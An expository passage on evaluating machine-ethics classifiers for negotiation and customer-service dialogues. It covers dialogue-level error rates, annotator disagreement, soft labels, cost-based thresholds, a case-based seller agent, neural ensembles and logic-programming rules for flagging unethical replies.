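An error rate that seems tolerable for single messages can be too high for whole dialogues. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of ethical messages, its errors are independent, and a reviewer looks at any dialogue with at least one flag. The probability that the classifier passes every message in an ethical 20-message dialogue is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the reviewer would have to look at about 88% of such dialogues.

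In a set of 1,000 such dialogues, 100 of which contain a single unethical message, the classifier would flag about 99 of the 100 and about 790 of the 900 blameless ones. Only 11% of the flagged dialogues would contain misconduct, compared with 10% of all the dialogues, so reviewing them would be barely better than reviewing a random sample. Requiring two flagged messages per dialogue would still flag 61% of the blameless dialogues, and it would miss many in which the seller lied once. If one flagged message is enough, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per message to flag only 10% of blameless dialogues.

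Real errors are probably not independent. A classifier that mistakes one agent's blunt style for misconduct may flag six of its messages in the same chat and none in the next. The false alarms are then concentrated in fewer dialogues, and the true figure is between 0.10 and 0.88. A builder can measure it directly by testing on complete dialogues.

The difference in units can also mislead researchers who compare base rates. Volkema, Fleck and Hofmeister (2010), in *Predicting Competitive-Unethical Negotiating Behavior and Its Consequences*, had 33 pairs of graduate students negotiate a property lease by e-mail. At least one party used a competitive or unethical tactic in 31 of the 33 negotiations (93.9%), and both parties did in 66.7%. Volkema and colleagues call these numbers considerably larger than the 13% they cite from Croson and colleagues. But that 13% (nearer 14% in the original) is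 a rate per opportunity, and each pair in Croson's study had eight opportunities. If the deceptions had been spread randomly across those opportunities, 69% of pairs would have had at least one. Volkema and colleagues also counted exaggerated offers, which most standards permit, and left out hiding one's bottom line because it was hard to measure. The two studies' results are compatible with similar levels of lying.

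Messages within a dialogue depend on each other, which also reduces the effective size of a test set. Two thousand messages from ten negotiators may contain little more information than ten cases if each person lies in a characteristic way. For a test with ten participants, Baygin and colleagues calculate that an accuracy of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.93, or from worse than a coin toss to excellent. Even a large test set covers only the wordings in it, and models of moral judgement can give a different output after a small rewording.

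### When annotators disagree

The calculations so far assume correct labels, which is reasonable when someone knows the facts. Two raters coded the first 120 games for Croson and colleagues with a reliability of 0.95 (1 is perfect), and they disagreed only about how to code threats. The experimenters had set the sums, so the raters could spot a false figure without any moral insight.

Agreement is lower when annotators must judge manipulation from the words alone. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five college students read conversations and marked whether each contained mental manipulation. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.429. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to label, and accusation, denial and feigned innocence hard. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 for its own data; by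 convention, both values count as moderate agreement. Annotators in the second study also rated their confidence. Those who chose the majority answer accounted for all of the total confidence in the median case, but for about 64% or less in a quarter of cases.

People may also agree less about the cases that matter most. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a dataset for detecting moralising language, five human annotators agreed more often on texts that did not moralise (57%) than on texts that did (22%). Language models showed the opposite pattern. None of these datasets consists of negotiations. If annotators knew about the crack, they would probably agree more about a false claim about the brakes than about feigned innocence. They might well agree less about a false limit than about feigned innocence.

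Kappa values from different datasets are hard to compare, because kappa falls when one category is rare. Suppose two annotators agree on 94 of 100 messages. If each calls half the messages unethical, kappa is 0.88. If each calls only five unethical, chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, and kappa drops to 0.37. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) describes the same effect among three experts who rated the realism of conversations. Most of their ratings were 4s and 5s, and kappa was very low despite strong consensus. In a market where misconduct is rare, a low kappa could mean that the annotators were confused or only that most sellers were honest. A builder should therefore publish the raw agreement and the share of each label along with kappa.

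*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on political text, separates annotator disagreement that better design can resolve, such as disagreement caused by vague guidelines or careless annotators, from disagreement that reflects who the annotators are. Telling annotators which standard to apply should settle disputes between those who applied different ones, but instructions are unlikely to resolve a disagreement over whether a buyer who says she is desperate is being manipulative or is merely sad.

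### What a majority vote hides

Most datasets settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. Suppose five annotators judge the claim "I can't go below $250", which they know is false. Three call it unethical and two call it normal bargaining, so the dataset records "unethical". It records the same label for the false claim "the brakes are fine", which all five call unethical. The labels give a classifier trained on them no information about how much the annotators disagreed.

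The narrow majority also limits what a test score can mean. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call the false limit unethical. A random panel of five would return a majority for "unethical" only 68% of the time, so a classifier that always gave the majority view of all potential annotators would still be marked wrong on 32% of such items. If a fifth of the test set were like this and the rest unanimous, that classifier's expected accuracy would be about 94%. A classifier that scored 98% on a large test set of this kind would have learned the quirks of a particular panel, which would not help it predict other people's judgments.

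*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) indicates how close current models come to such limits. Three people labelled each of 500 short moral cases chosen for clarity. Their pairwise agreement was 0.881, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.755. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. The human figure measures agreement between pairs of annotators, while the model figures measure agreement with the majority, so their similarity does not show that the models are as good as people. With three annotators and two possible answers, a pairwise agreement of 0.881 implies a split vote on roughly 18% of cases. Each annotator therefore matched the majority about 94% of the time, partly because their own vote counted towards it. Separate scores for the split and unanimous cases would be more informative.

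Machidon and colleagues also asked annotators to explain why an act in an everyday moral case was wrong by choosing from ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness and promise-keeping. The overlap between two annotators' choices was 0.420, where 1 means identical sets, and between a person's and a model's it was 0.350. People who agree on the verdict often disagree about the reasons, and models differ from people somewhat more than people differ from each other. This could matter for a negotiation agent when the case changes. Someone who objects to an invented offer because it is false should object equally to one that leaves the buyer no worse off, while someone who objects because of the harm might not.

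### Training on the votes

A builder can keep the votes instead of discarding them. The training target for the false limit then becomes 0.6 for "unethical" and 0.4 for "ethical", known as a soft label, in place of 1 and 0. Training proceeds as before and minimises the cross-entropy

H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where p is the distribution of votes, q is the classifier's output and the sum runs over the categories. With the majority label as target, the loss keeps shrinking as the output for "unethical" approaches 1. With the soft label, the loss is 0.67 at an output of 0.6 and rises to 0.98 at an output of 0.9, so training pulls the classifier towards the actual split.

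Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two methods on politeness ratings, on judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, and on ambiguous images. Soft labels improved accuracy on the sentence task from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two. They also brought the outputs closer to the annotators' votes, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match. Singh and colleagues reported an average improvement of 32%, but their results table supports that figure only for the images. The divergence fell by about 16% for politeness, the closest of the three to an ethical label, and by 13% for the sentence task.

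Soft labels may help most with contested cases. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers arguments that leave a premise unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit arguments, and majority voting tended to label these "none". With soft labels, recall on them rose from 0.608 to 0.706, although the researchers call the results preliminary and do not claim to have isolated the cause. Majority voting could also remove subtle bargaining tactics from a dataset, for example if two of five annotators notice a veiled threat and the other three do not.

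Ren and colleagues modelled each annotator. Their data held 35,108 tweets labelled by 23 people, with three or four votes on most tweets. They added a layer to BERT that adjusts its output according to who is labelling, which raised macro F1 on individual votes from 62.6 to 72.8. Giving each annotator only a fixed bias towards or away from each label raised it to 66.8, so some of the disagreement came from some annotators being stricter than others. An agent deciding whether to send a message needs a single verdict, but when the researchers averaged the outputs for all 23 annotators to get one, the stronger model did substantially worse than plain BERT at matching the aggregated labels.

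A classifier can also be scored against how people's votes split. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the share of people who find an act acceptable with the share of repeated runs in which a language model does. If 60% of people accept a bluff and the model accepts it in 95 runs out of 100, the gap is 0.35, even though the model would count as right if scored against the majority label.

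A soft label does not show why annotators disagreed. A score of 0.4 for "someone else has offered $260" might mean that 40% of annotators object to inventing offers, or that all of them object and 40% suspect this one is invented. Checking the seller's records would settle the second disagreement but not the first, which is about norms rather than missing information. Builders can tell the two apart only if annotators record their view of the facts separately from their verdict.

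### Unequal costs and the choice of threshold

The threshold, or cut-off score for flagging a message, need not be 0.5. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses. For the 10,000 messages, a higher threshold might reduce recall from 90% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%. The classifier would then flag 395 messages, 300 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.67. It would flag a dialogue of 20 ethical messages with probability 0.18. But it would miss 200 unethical messages instead of 50, so whether the higher threshold is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

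Let a false alarm cost C and a miss cost M. If a message has probability p of being unethical, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and passing it has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C / (C + M)

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states this result in a scaled form, in which the two costs add up to 1 and the best threshold equals the cost of a false alarm. That threshold is 0.5 only when the two costs are equal, and accuracy is a sensible measure only under that assumption. Flores and colleagues surveyed papers from three 2024 conferences with the help of a language model, and found that more than half of the papers at two of the conferences still used accuracy.

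In the bicycle sale, the harm from a classifier's mistakes depends on the tactic. Missing a lie about the brakes could put someone in hospital, while a false alarm means the seller takes a moment to confirm that the brakes work. If the miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold for flagging a claim should be 1/21, or just under 0.05. For a false price limit, a builder might think silencing an honest seller is three times as bad as letting a bluff through, which gives a threshold of 0.75. One classifier can use both thresholds if it also identifies the topic of the claim.

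By the same reasoning, the original classifier is worth using only if a miss is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm, because compared with passing every message, it prevents 450 misses and causes 950 false alarms (950/450 ≈ 2.1). Below that ratio, the program that always answers "ethical" is the better choice. False alarms inconvenience the principal, who pays for the agent, while misses harm the other party, so whoever sets the ratio decides how much the other party's loss counts.

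The threshold formula also requires calibrated probabilities. For example, about 30% of the messages that score 0.3 should be unethical. A classifier can rank messages well without being calibrated. Baygin and colleagues constructed three sets of scores that ranked positive cases above negative ones equally well but had calibration slopes of 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52, where 1 is ideal. The scores with a slope of 0.52 were far too close to 0 or 1, so a threshold of 0.05 would miss some messages that should be flagged.

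A change in the base rate also upsets calibration. The bicycle classifier gave a probability of 0.62 that a message was misleading when it mentioned a rival buyer and had a high price. Suppose half of its training messages were misleading, but only 5% of messages are misleading in the market where it now works. Correcting for this means multiplying the odds of 0.62 to 0.38 by 5/95, which lowers the probability to about 0.08. This assumes that honest and misleading messages each look the same as they did in training. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag the message only if its probability were left uncorrected.

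## Classifiers that score an action on a few numbers

Early classifiers for selling agents judged an action using a few numbers that described how it affected people, without reading any messages. In *Using CBR for Eliciting Applied Ethics of a Domain* (2009), Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee described a seller agent that scores its own sales this way. They considered philosophers' ethical codes too abstract to compare with a program's behaviour in a shop, so they wanted the program to build a concrete code from its own experience.

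### A seller that remembers its sales

In case-based reasoning (CBR), a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. CBR suits fields where nobody can write down a good general theory. Its counterpart in ethics is casuistry, which argues from particular cases rather than from principles.

The seller is a robot in a shop or a program in an online one, and the buyer is a person. The seller knows the details of its stock and has a single goal, which is to increase its income. Each sale has five steps:

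1. Retrieval: the agent finds out what the buyer needs and searches its memory for a similar past situation.
2. Action: if it finds one in which it acted ethically, it does the same again. If it finds none, or finds one with an unethical score, it picks another action that serves its goal.
3. Feedback: after the sale, the buyer reports how much pleasure and displeasure it caused and how long each lasted.
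4. Scoring: a formula turns these answers into a number, and a table turns the number into a label.
5. Storage: the agent saves the situation, the action and the score as a new case.

No annotator takes part, because the label comes from the buyer's answers and the formula. The norm behind the formula is hedonistic act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the pleasure and displeasure it produces:

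score = Σ (pleasure × duration) − Σ (displeasure × duration)

Each sum runs over the people affected. In an earlier version by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, the program also multiplied by the probability of each effect. Leaving out the probability makes sense when the sale has already happened and the buyer can report how it went.

The buyer answers in words, which the agent converts to numbers: "none" is 0, "very low" 0.2, "low" 0.4, "average" 0.6, "high" 0.8 and "very high" 1. The final score gets one of five labels:

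| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 to below 0.2 | full unethical |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | unethical |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | so so |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | ethical |
| 0.8 to 1 | full ethical |

### The concealed difference

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee illustrate the method with one sale. A buyer wants an item with properties a, b and c, but the shop only has one with a, b and d. The selling agent finds no ethical precedent in its memory. It conceals the item's details because that will probably improve its chance of a sale, and the buyer takes the item.

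The buyer later reports average pleasure for an average time, and high displeasure for a short time ("low" on the scale). The score is

0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04

and the label is "full unethical". The agent stores the case. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee read it as a rule of selling ethics, that it is fully unethical to conceal concrete information about an item in order to sell more and raise one's income.

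Most people would probably agree with the rule, which also condemns the silence about the brakes in move (e). But the evidence for it is one buyer's reaction to a whole sale. A buyer who knew exactly what he was getting but was annoyed by a late delivery could have given the same four answers. The agent would then have stored the same score, with no indication that the delivery was the problem. The researchers knew that concealment caused the buyer's reaction because they had written the example.

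### Testing the scale

A score of 0.04 is positive, which under the formula means the sale did the buyer slightly more good than harm, yet it gets the worst label in the table. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee state that the result for a single buyer lies between 0 and 1, but the formula can give anything from −1 to 1. If the displeasure had lasted an average time instead of a short one, the score would have been 0.36 − 0.48 = −0.12, and the table has no label for negative numbers.

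This problem is common. Four questions with six possible answers each allow 1,296 combinations, and 563 of them (43%) give a negative score. Only 104 give a score of 0.6 or more, the minimum for a sale to count as ethical. Real buyers would not choose all the combinations equally often, but ordinary answers can also give an honest sale a low score. An honest sale that brings average pleasure for an average time and no displeasure scores 0.36, which is "unethical". If someone buys a brake cable and feels nothing about it, the sale scores 0, and the agent would put it in the same class as the concealment.

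Adding 1 to the score and halving the result makes it actually run from 0 to 1. The concealment then scores 0.52 and the version with longer displeasure scores 0.44, which are both "so so". The condemnation that the example was supposed to demonstrate therefore came from the faulty scale.

A utilitarian would compare an act with its alternatives rather than judge it by its score alone. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier program called Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham, that calculates the utility of each option and chooses the highest. In the 2009 example, the agent could have told the buyer about the difference. If the buyer would still have bought the item and reported average pleasure for an average time, with no displeasure, honesty would have scored 0.36 against 0.04 for concealment, and no table of labels would be needed to prefer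 it. But if he would have left the shop feeling neither pleasure nor displeasure, honesty would have scored 0, less than concealment.

### Lies that please the buyer

None of the four numbers measures whether the seller told the truth. Suppose the bicycle seller's agent invents the $260 offer, as in move (c), and the buyer believes it. He pays $270, loves the bicycle and never learns the offer was fake. He reports high, long-lasting pleasure and no displeasure, so the sale scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is "ethical". The agent will use the same lie on the next buyer like him. As with the fairness ratings in *Project Deal*, people can report being satisfied even when they got a worse price.

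The score also doesn't account for consent. Suppose one buyer accepts a cracked brake in return for a discount, and another never hears about the crack. Both might be equally annoyed when they have to replace the brake. If their other answers also match, the two sales get the same score, although only the second seller hid the crack. The date of the feedback matters too, because a buyer who answers on the day of the sale cannot report a brake that fails a month later.

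Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee counted only the buyer, for simplicity, and say that a more precise calculation should include everyone affected. That would include the seller and a pedestrian whom the bicycle hits. If the seller gets high pleasure for a long time from the sale in which the agent concealed the details, the total rises from 0.04 to 0.68 and the label changes from "full unethical" to "ethical". With two or more people, the total can also exceed 1, so the table would need another correction.

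They also list the agent's responsibility for the action and how voluntary it was as inputs, though the worked example uses neither. For voluntariness, they cite formulas by Wilhelmiina Hämäläinen, which are based on Catholic ethics and take account of ignorance, strong emotion, fear, violence and habit. Ignorance is the most relevant of these to software. An agent that says the brakes are fine because its principal told it so is less to blame than one that made up the claim. These inputs would help to assign blame, but they would not record that the claim about the brakes was false.

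Case-based reasoning can take truthfulness into account. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe Truth-Teller, a program that Kevin Ashley and Bruce McLaren published in 1994. It compares real dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, and it represents the reasons for telling the truth or lying in each case. Its cases therefore include truthfulness, which the four numbers leave out, but someone has to write those reasons down first.

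The 2009 agent also has to use a tactic on someone before it can learn that the tactic is wrong. Once it has stored the concealment as unethical, it looks for another action that raises its income, and it might next falsely claim that the item has property c. How many customers it would mislead before it ran out of tactics depends largely on which situations it treats as similar, and the paper doesn't describe retrieval in detail. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee call their system "preliminary and imperfect", which seems fair.

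### A neural network in place of the formula

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee (2009), in *An artificial neural network approach for creating an ethical artificial agent*, used a neural network instead of a fixed formula to determine from several factors whether an action is ethically permissible. The network is part of the reasoning of a belief-desire-intention agent, a common design in which the program stores its beliefs, goals and chosen plans separately. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe the inputs as weighted features from hedonistic act utilitarianism, such as the pleasure and displeasure of the agent and of other people affected.

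A small neural network extends the weighted sum that scored the message about a rival buyer. It first computes several weighted sums of the inputs and passes each through a curve, which gives the hidden values h₁, h₂ and so on. It then takes a weighted sum of those:

hⱼ = f(wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + bⱼ), and p = f(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + c)

In a typical network of the period, f is the same function used earlier to turn the sum into a probability, and training adjusts all the weights together.

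The hidden values let the effect of one input depend on another. In a single weighted sum, an extra hour of displeasure lowers the score by the same amount whether the buyer is mildly irritated or furious. A network can learn that the extra hour matters more when he is furious, which the 2009 formula represents by multiplying the intensity of the displeasure by its duration. It can also learn relations that nobody thought to put in a formula.

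A network trained on people's verdicts doesn't need the faulty table either. If people label an honest sale with average pleasure "permissible", training pushes the output toward "permissible", whatever the sale would have scored under the formula. Tolmeijer and colleagues class the 2009 network as a system whose builders tested it against non-experts' judgement, so the standard was ordinary moral opinion rather than the view of ethicists or the law.

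Training cannot restore information missing from the inputs, so the network must still classify an honest seller and a lying one the same way if their customers are equally pleased.

Judging an action in advance is harder, because the agent must forecast the buyer's pleasure and displeasure. Suppose it expects a 5% chance that the buyer will discover the invented offer, and that he would then feel high displeasure for a long time. The expected displeasure is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.03, far less than the 0.64 for the pleasure he is likely to get from the bicycle. A lie therefore looks more acceptable when it is less likely to be discovered. This is close to the pragmatist's view of bargaining, although the network's inputs came from a different theory.

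Learning systems were a small part of machine ethics at the time. Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed 49 papers and found that only about 10% took a pure learning approach. Most of the others used logic and hand-written rules. Marcello Guarini had trained networks on moral cases in 2006, but those cases did not involve negotiation.

### Five networks and a vote

Rekabdar, Joorabian and Shadgar (2012), in *Artificial Neural Network Ensemble Approach for Creating a Negotiation Model*, applied neural networks to negotiation. Their "ethical classifier" is an ensemble, a group of networks whose combined outputs give one verdict. They report that it recognised ethical conduct better than other widely used methods, but their abstract gives no figures.

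A result like this is hard to compare with those of other researchers. As late as 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues found that machine ethics had no benchmarks, few datasets and no consensus on the correct output. More than half of the papers they reviewed had no evaluation or only an informal one, so an experimental comparison was more than most builders offered.

There is a good mathematical reason to expect an ensemble to do better than one network. Suppose five classifiers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

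10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

Voting has reduced the error rate from 20% to 6% without improving any of the classifiers. The majority would be right 90% of the time with three classifiers and 99% with eleven. But the classifiers have to be better than chance. If each of the five were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 32% of the time.

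Many ensembles average the members' outputs instead of counting votes. If Fᵢ is the output of network i, F̄ is the average output and d is the correct answer, then

(F̄ − d)² = average of (Fᵢ − d)² − average of (Fᵢ − F̄)²

The first term on the right is the members' average squared error, and the second measures how much the members differ from each other. Suppose three networks give a misleading message scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, where the correct answer is 1. Their average squared error is 0.22 and their spread is 0.06, so the squared error of the combined score is 0.16. Three identical networks would have no spread, so averaging them would not reduce the error.

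Builders therefore try to make the members differ. They can start each network from different random weights or train each on a different sample of the examples. Negative correlation learning, which Rekabdar and colleagues cite, trains the networks together and rewards each one both for being right and for differing from the group's average.

### Shared errors and wrong labels

The figure of 94% depends on independence, which is unlikely when all the networks have the same inputs. Suppose that 10% of cases are lies that buyers never discover, and that all five networks pass them because the buyers were happy. On the remaining cases their errors are independent, and each network is still right 80% of the time overall:

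| Cases that all five get wrong | Accuracy of each network | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| none beyond coincidence | 80% | 94% |
| 10% | 80% | 89% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, the networks are all wrong on the same cases, so voting does not reduce errors. Different starting weights would not help much, because every network's input lacks the same fact.

Shared errors also make agreement among the networks misleading. If their errors were independent, all five networks would be wrong together in about 3 cases out of 10,000. In the second row of the table, this happens in 1,000 out of 10,000. If the system acted on unanimous verdicts and sent only split ones to a person, the reviewer would see none of these errors.

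Giving the members different information makes their errors more independent. One could take the price, another the text of the chat, and a third the seller's instructions and records. But a simple majority vote can overrule the classifier with the best evidence. Suppose the seller lies about having an offer of $260. If one of five classifiers can check the seller's records and finds no such offer, while the other four have only a plausible sentence and a reasonable price, the lie passes by four votes to one. It would be better to let the classifier with the records overrule the others on claims that the records can settle.

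The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the mistakes have a pattern. If 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong at random, an ensemble that is actually right 94% of the time would match about 85% of the labels (0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1), so it would look worse than it is. Random mistakes in the training labels tend to cancel out if there are enough examples.

Systematic errors in the labels do not cancel out. Suppose 20 of 100 sales involve a lie, and the buyers discover only 10 of the lies. If the labels come from the buyers' feedback, the other 10 dishonest sales go into the dataset as ethical. An ensemble that reproduced these labels perfectly would score 100% on the test and miss half the lies. Adding more networks could only bring it closer to the wrong labels. The builder would discover the problem only by checking some of the sales against the facts.

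## Rules learned from labelled customer-service replies

In 2019, computer scientists at the universities of L'Aquila and Bari were working on a program that evaluates a company representative's messages to customers against the company's own code of ethics. The representative can be a human or a chatbot. The 2009 selling agent, by contrast, did not analyse messages when it evaluated its sales. The newer program applies written rules, so a person can see which rule produced each result.

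Codes of ethics are hard to apply directly. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines* (2019), quote one that promises "easy to understand, professional and accurate" correspondence. They argue that no expert could write rules for every situation the promise covers, so they write down the few clear rules and learn the rest from replies that people have labelled.

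### Facts, rules and "not"

The rules are in answer set programming (ASP), a kind of logic programming in which a program consists of facts and rules. A separate piece of software, the solver, works out what follows from them. A rule has the form

H ← A₁, …, Aₘ, not Aₘ₊₁, …, not Aₙ

and means that H is true if A₁ to Aₘ are true and the solver can safely assume that the rest are false. A fact is a rule without conditions. The solver's output is an answer set, a consistent collection of everything that follows from the program. Some programs have several answer sets or none, but the simple ones below have exactly one.

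In these rules, "not" means "not known". An invented rule for the bicycle sale could be:

```
unethical(sale) ← defect(D), not disclosed(D)
```

If the facts include `defect(brake)` and nothing about disclosure, the solver concludes that the sale is unethical. If the seller then mentions the crack and the program adds `disclosed(brake)`, that conclusion no longer follows. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic when a new premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. Dyoub and her co-authors chose ASP partly because ethical rules allow exceptions.

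The invented rule covers move (e), where the seller does not mention the brakes. A classifier that reads one message at a time cannot detect this omission. But the rule would also classify her greeting as unethical, because she has not mentioned the brakes yet. The program should apply the rule only when the two sides are about to agree, and someone must already have recorded the defect.

### Learning a rule from five replies

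Inductive logic programming (ILP) finds rules that fit labelled examples. The learner starts with background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ (here the unethical replies) and negative examples E⁻. It searches for a set of rules H such that B and H together imply every positive example and no negative one. The user also supplies mode declarations, which list the conditions and conclusions that a rule may contain and so limit the search.

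In the main example, a customer asks about a product and an employee promotes it as environmentally friendly, which has nothing to do with the request. Dyoub and colleagues consider this a breach of honesty, because the employee is using an irrelevant but sensitive slogan to attract the customer. They gave the learner five replies:

| Reply | Sensitive slogan | Relevant | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
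| environmentally friendly | yes | no | unethical |
| xxx | yes | no | unethical |
| yyy | yes | no | unethical |
| zzz | no | yes | not unethical |
| eee | no | yes | not unethical |

Four of the replies are placeholders with no wording at all. The learner, a program called XHAIL, works in three steps:

1. Abduction: it lists the conclusions that the rules must produce, which are the three "unethical" labels.
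2. Deduction: for each conclusion, it collects every permitted condition that holds for that reply, and replaces the name of the reply with a variable, V.
3. Induction: it deletes as many conditions and duplicate rules as it can while still getting all the examples right.

After 1.671 seconds on a laptop, XHAIL produced this rule:

```
unethical(V) ← sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V)
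```

Every slogan in the table is irrelevant and every other reply is relevant, so two shorter rules fit the five examples just as well as this one: "all sensitive slogans are unethical" and "all irrelevant replies are unethical". XHAIL is biased towards shorter rules, so it is unclear why it kept both conditions. Five examples can be enough, but only if they are chosen to separate the candidate rules. Here, a relevant slogan labelled "not unethical" would have excluded the first alternative, and a harmless remark about the weather with the same label would have excluded the second.

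With further examples, the program also learned that employees should not give one client's information to another without authorisation, and should not speak badly of a competitor. The second rule forbids even true criticism, so an employee would break it by warning a customer that a rival uses substandard materials, even if the customer welcomed the warning. Learning the three rules together increased the induction time from 0.055 seconds to 8.809 seconds. XHAIL scales poorly, as its users acknowledge, and has to start again from the whole set of examples whenever a new one arrives.

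*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) instead uses ILED, a learner that revises its rules one case at a time. The first case was an unsupported claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, labelled unethical. ILED learned from it that every answer is unethical. The second case was an acceptable answer with supporting evidence, so ILED narrowed the rule to answers without evidence. A later message told customers they would get fat without the product, which exploited emotions and spread a false belief. The next case exploited emotions without spreading a false belief and was labelled "not unethical". ILED then added a rule against spreading false beliefs, but none against exploiting emotions.

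### From a chat message to an alert

Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, built a prototype that applies such rules in a chat. A customer types "what are the features of ProductX?" and receives the answer "ProductX is environmentally friendly". The system then goes through these steps:

1. Extraction: one program copies the answer from the chat window.
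2. Translation: a parser turns the sentence into the fact `environmentally_friendly(productX)`.
3. Reasoning: the solver combines this fact with the learned rule and with stored knowledge, which already lists the phrase as a sensitive slogan.
4. Verdict: the solver finds no fact about relevance, assumes the slogan is irrelevant and derives `unethical(environmentally_friendly(productX))`.
5. Justification: the answer set contains the facts behind the verdict as well as the verdict itself, and the system displays both.
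6. Alert: a monitoring program notifies the representative.

By then the customer has read the answer, although the same component could check answers before they are sent. If someone adds the fact `relevant(environmentally_friendly(productX))`, the solver no longer derives the verdict.

The verdict is debatable, since the customer asked for the product's features and many people would count being environmentally friendly as one of them. The fact about relevance also mentions only the answer, not the question. Once it is in the knowledge base, the rule will not flag the slogan for any later customer, even one who asked when the parcel would arrive. The rule also doesn't check whether the product really is environmentally friendly; a separate, hand-written rule forbids giving customers incorrect information.

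### When no rule applies

Before the system had the slogan rule, the answer set contained neither "ethical" nor "unethical" for this reply. When this happens, the system prompts a human expert to label the case. Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2021) write in *Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues with a MAS* that the expert must also supply the background knowledge, the mode declarations and the example in a suitable file format. ILED learns a rule from these and adds it to the knowledge base, and the solver evaluates the reply again. The expert therefore needs to know logic programming as well as the company's ethics. The group planned to automate the mode declarations.

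Taken literally, this procedure would send most ethical replies to the expert, because all the rules the group published are for labelling replies unethical. A reply such as "we open at nine" matches none of them and gets no verdict, just like a new kind of misconduct. The slogan also gets no verdict once its relevance is on record. If 5% of replies were unethical, the expert would have to review most of the other 95%. A builder could avoid this by adding a rule that a reply is ethical unless the solver can prove otherwise, but then new kinds of misconduct would pass unnoticed.

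### The burden of proof

The condition "not relevant" puts the burden of proof on the speaker, because a slogan counts as irrelevant until someone records that it is relevant. The opposite default is just as easy to write:

```
unethical(V) ← sensitiveSlogan(V), irrelevant(V), answer(V)
```

This version of the rule applies only if the slogan is recorded as irrelevant, so whoever objects to the slogan has to show that it is. The two rules give different results only when nobody has recorded whether the slogan is relevant, which is usual in a negotiation between strangers.

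Suppose a rule classifies mentioning a rival offer as unethical unless the offer is on record. If the seller's own software runs the rule and has complete records, it will classify move (c) correctly for both honest and lying sellers. The buyer's software has no access to those records, so it would either flag every seller who mentions a rival offer, including the honest ones, or pass them all, including the liars, depending on whether it assumes by default that the offer is on record.

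Choosing the default label is a crude way of choosing a threshold. When no rule applies, a builder might default to "unethical" for a seller who says the brakes are fine and to "ethical" for one who states a price limit. But there are only two labels to choose from, and these rules do not produce a probability that would allow anything in between.

### Readable reasons

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) makes the general case for this approach. People can read the rules, trace a verdict to its conditions and correct a rule they disagree with. A learner can also learn from few examples, because it uses background knowledge as well. Both advantages matter in ethics, where labelled cases are scarce and someone accused of misconduct will want to know why. The paper cites experiments by Stephen Muggleton and co-authors in which participants could not work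 out a concept from the data on their own, but applied it correctly once they had the rule that an ILP system had learned. This is good evidence that people can use such rules, but not evidence about whether a rule about conduct is right.

The explanations also leave out the reasons for facts that a person entered by hand. The system can report that the reply is a sensitive slogan and that nobody has shown it to be relevant, but it cannot explain why "environmentally friendly" is a sensitive slogan. A text classifier would have to learn from many examples which phrases are slogans. Here someone has already listed them, which is much of the reason the system needs fewer examples.

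Disagreement between annotators can also make the task, as strictly defined, unsolvable. Suppose two replies have the same recorded facts, but one annotator calls the first unethical and another calls the second acceptable. Any rule based on those facts will give both replies the same label, so no rule can match both annotations. A network trained on the same two labels would give both replies a score near 0.5.

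### A very small test

Dyoub and colleagues tested the 2021 prototype on "a very small set of examples" that were similar to each other. They report no accuracy, precision or recall. Even if the prototype had judged ten out of ten examples correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would extend down to 69%. To get more data, they set up a website where people could describe real or invented experiences with customer service.

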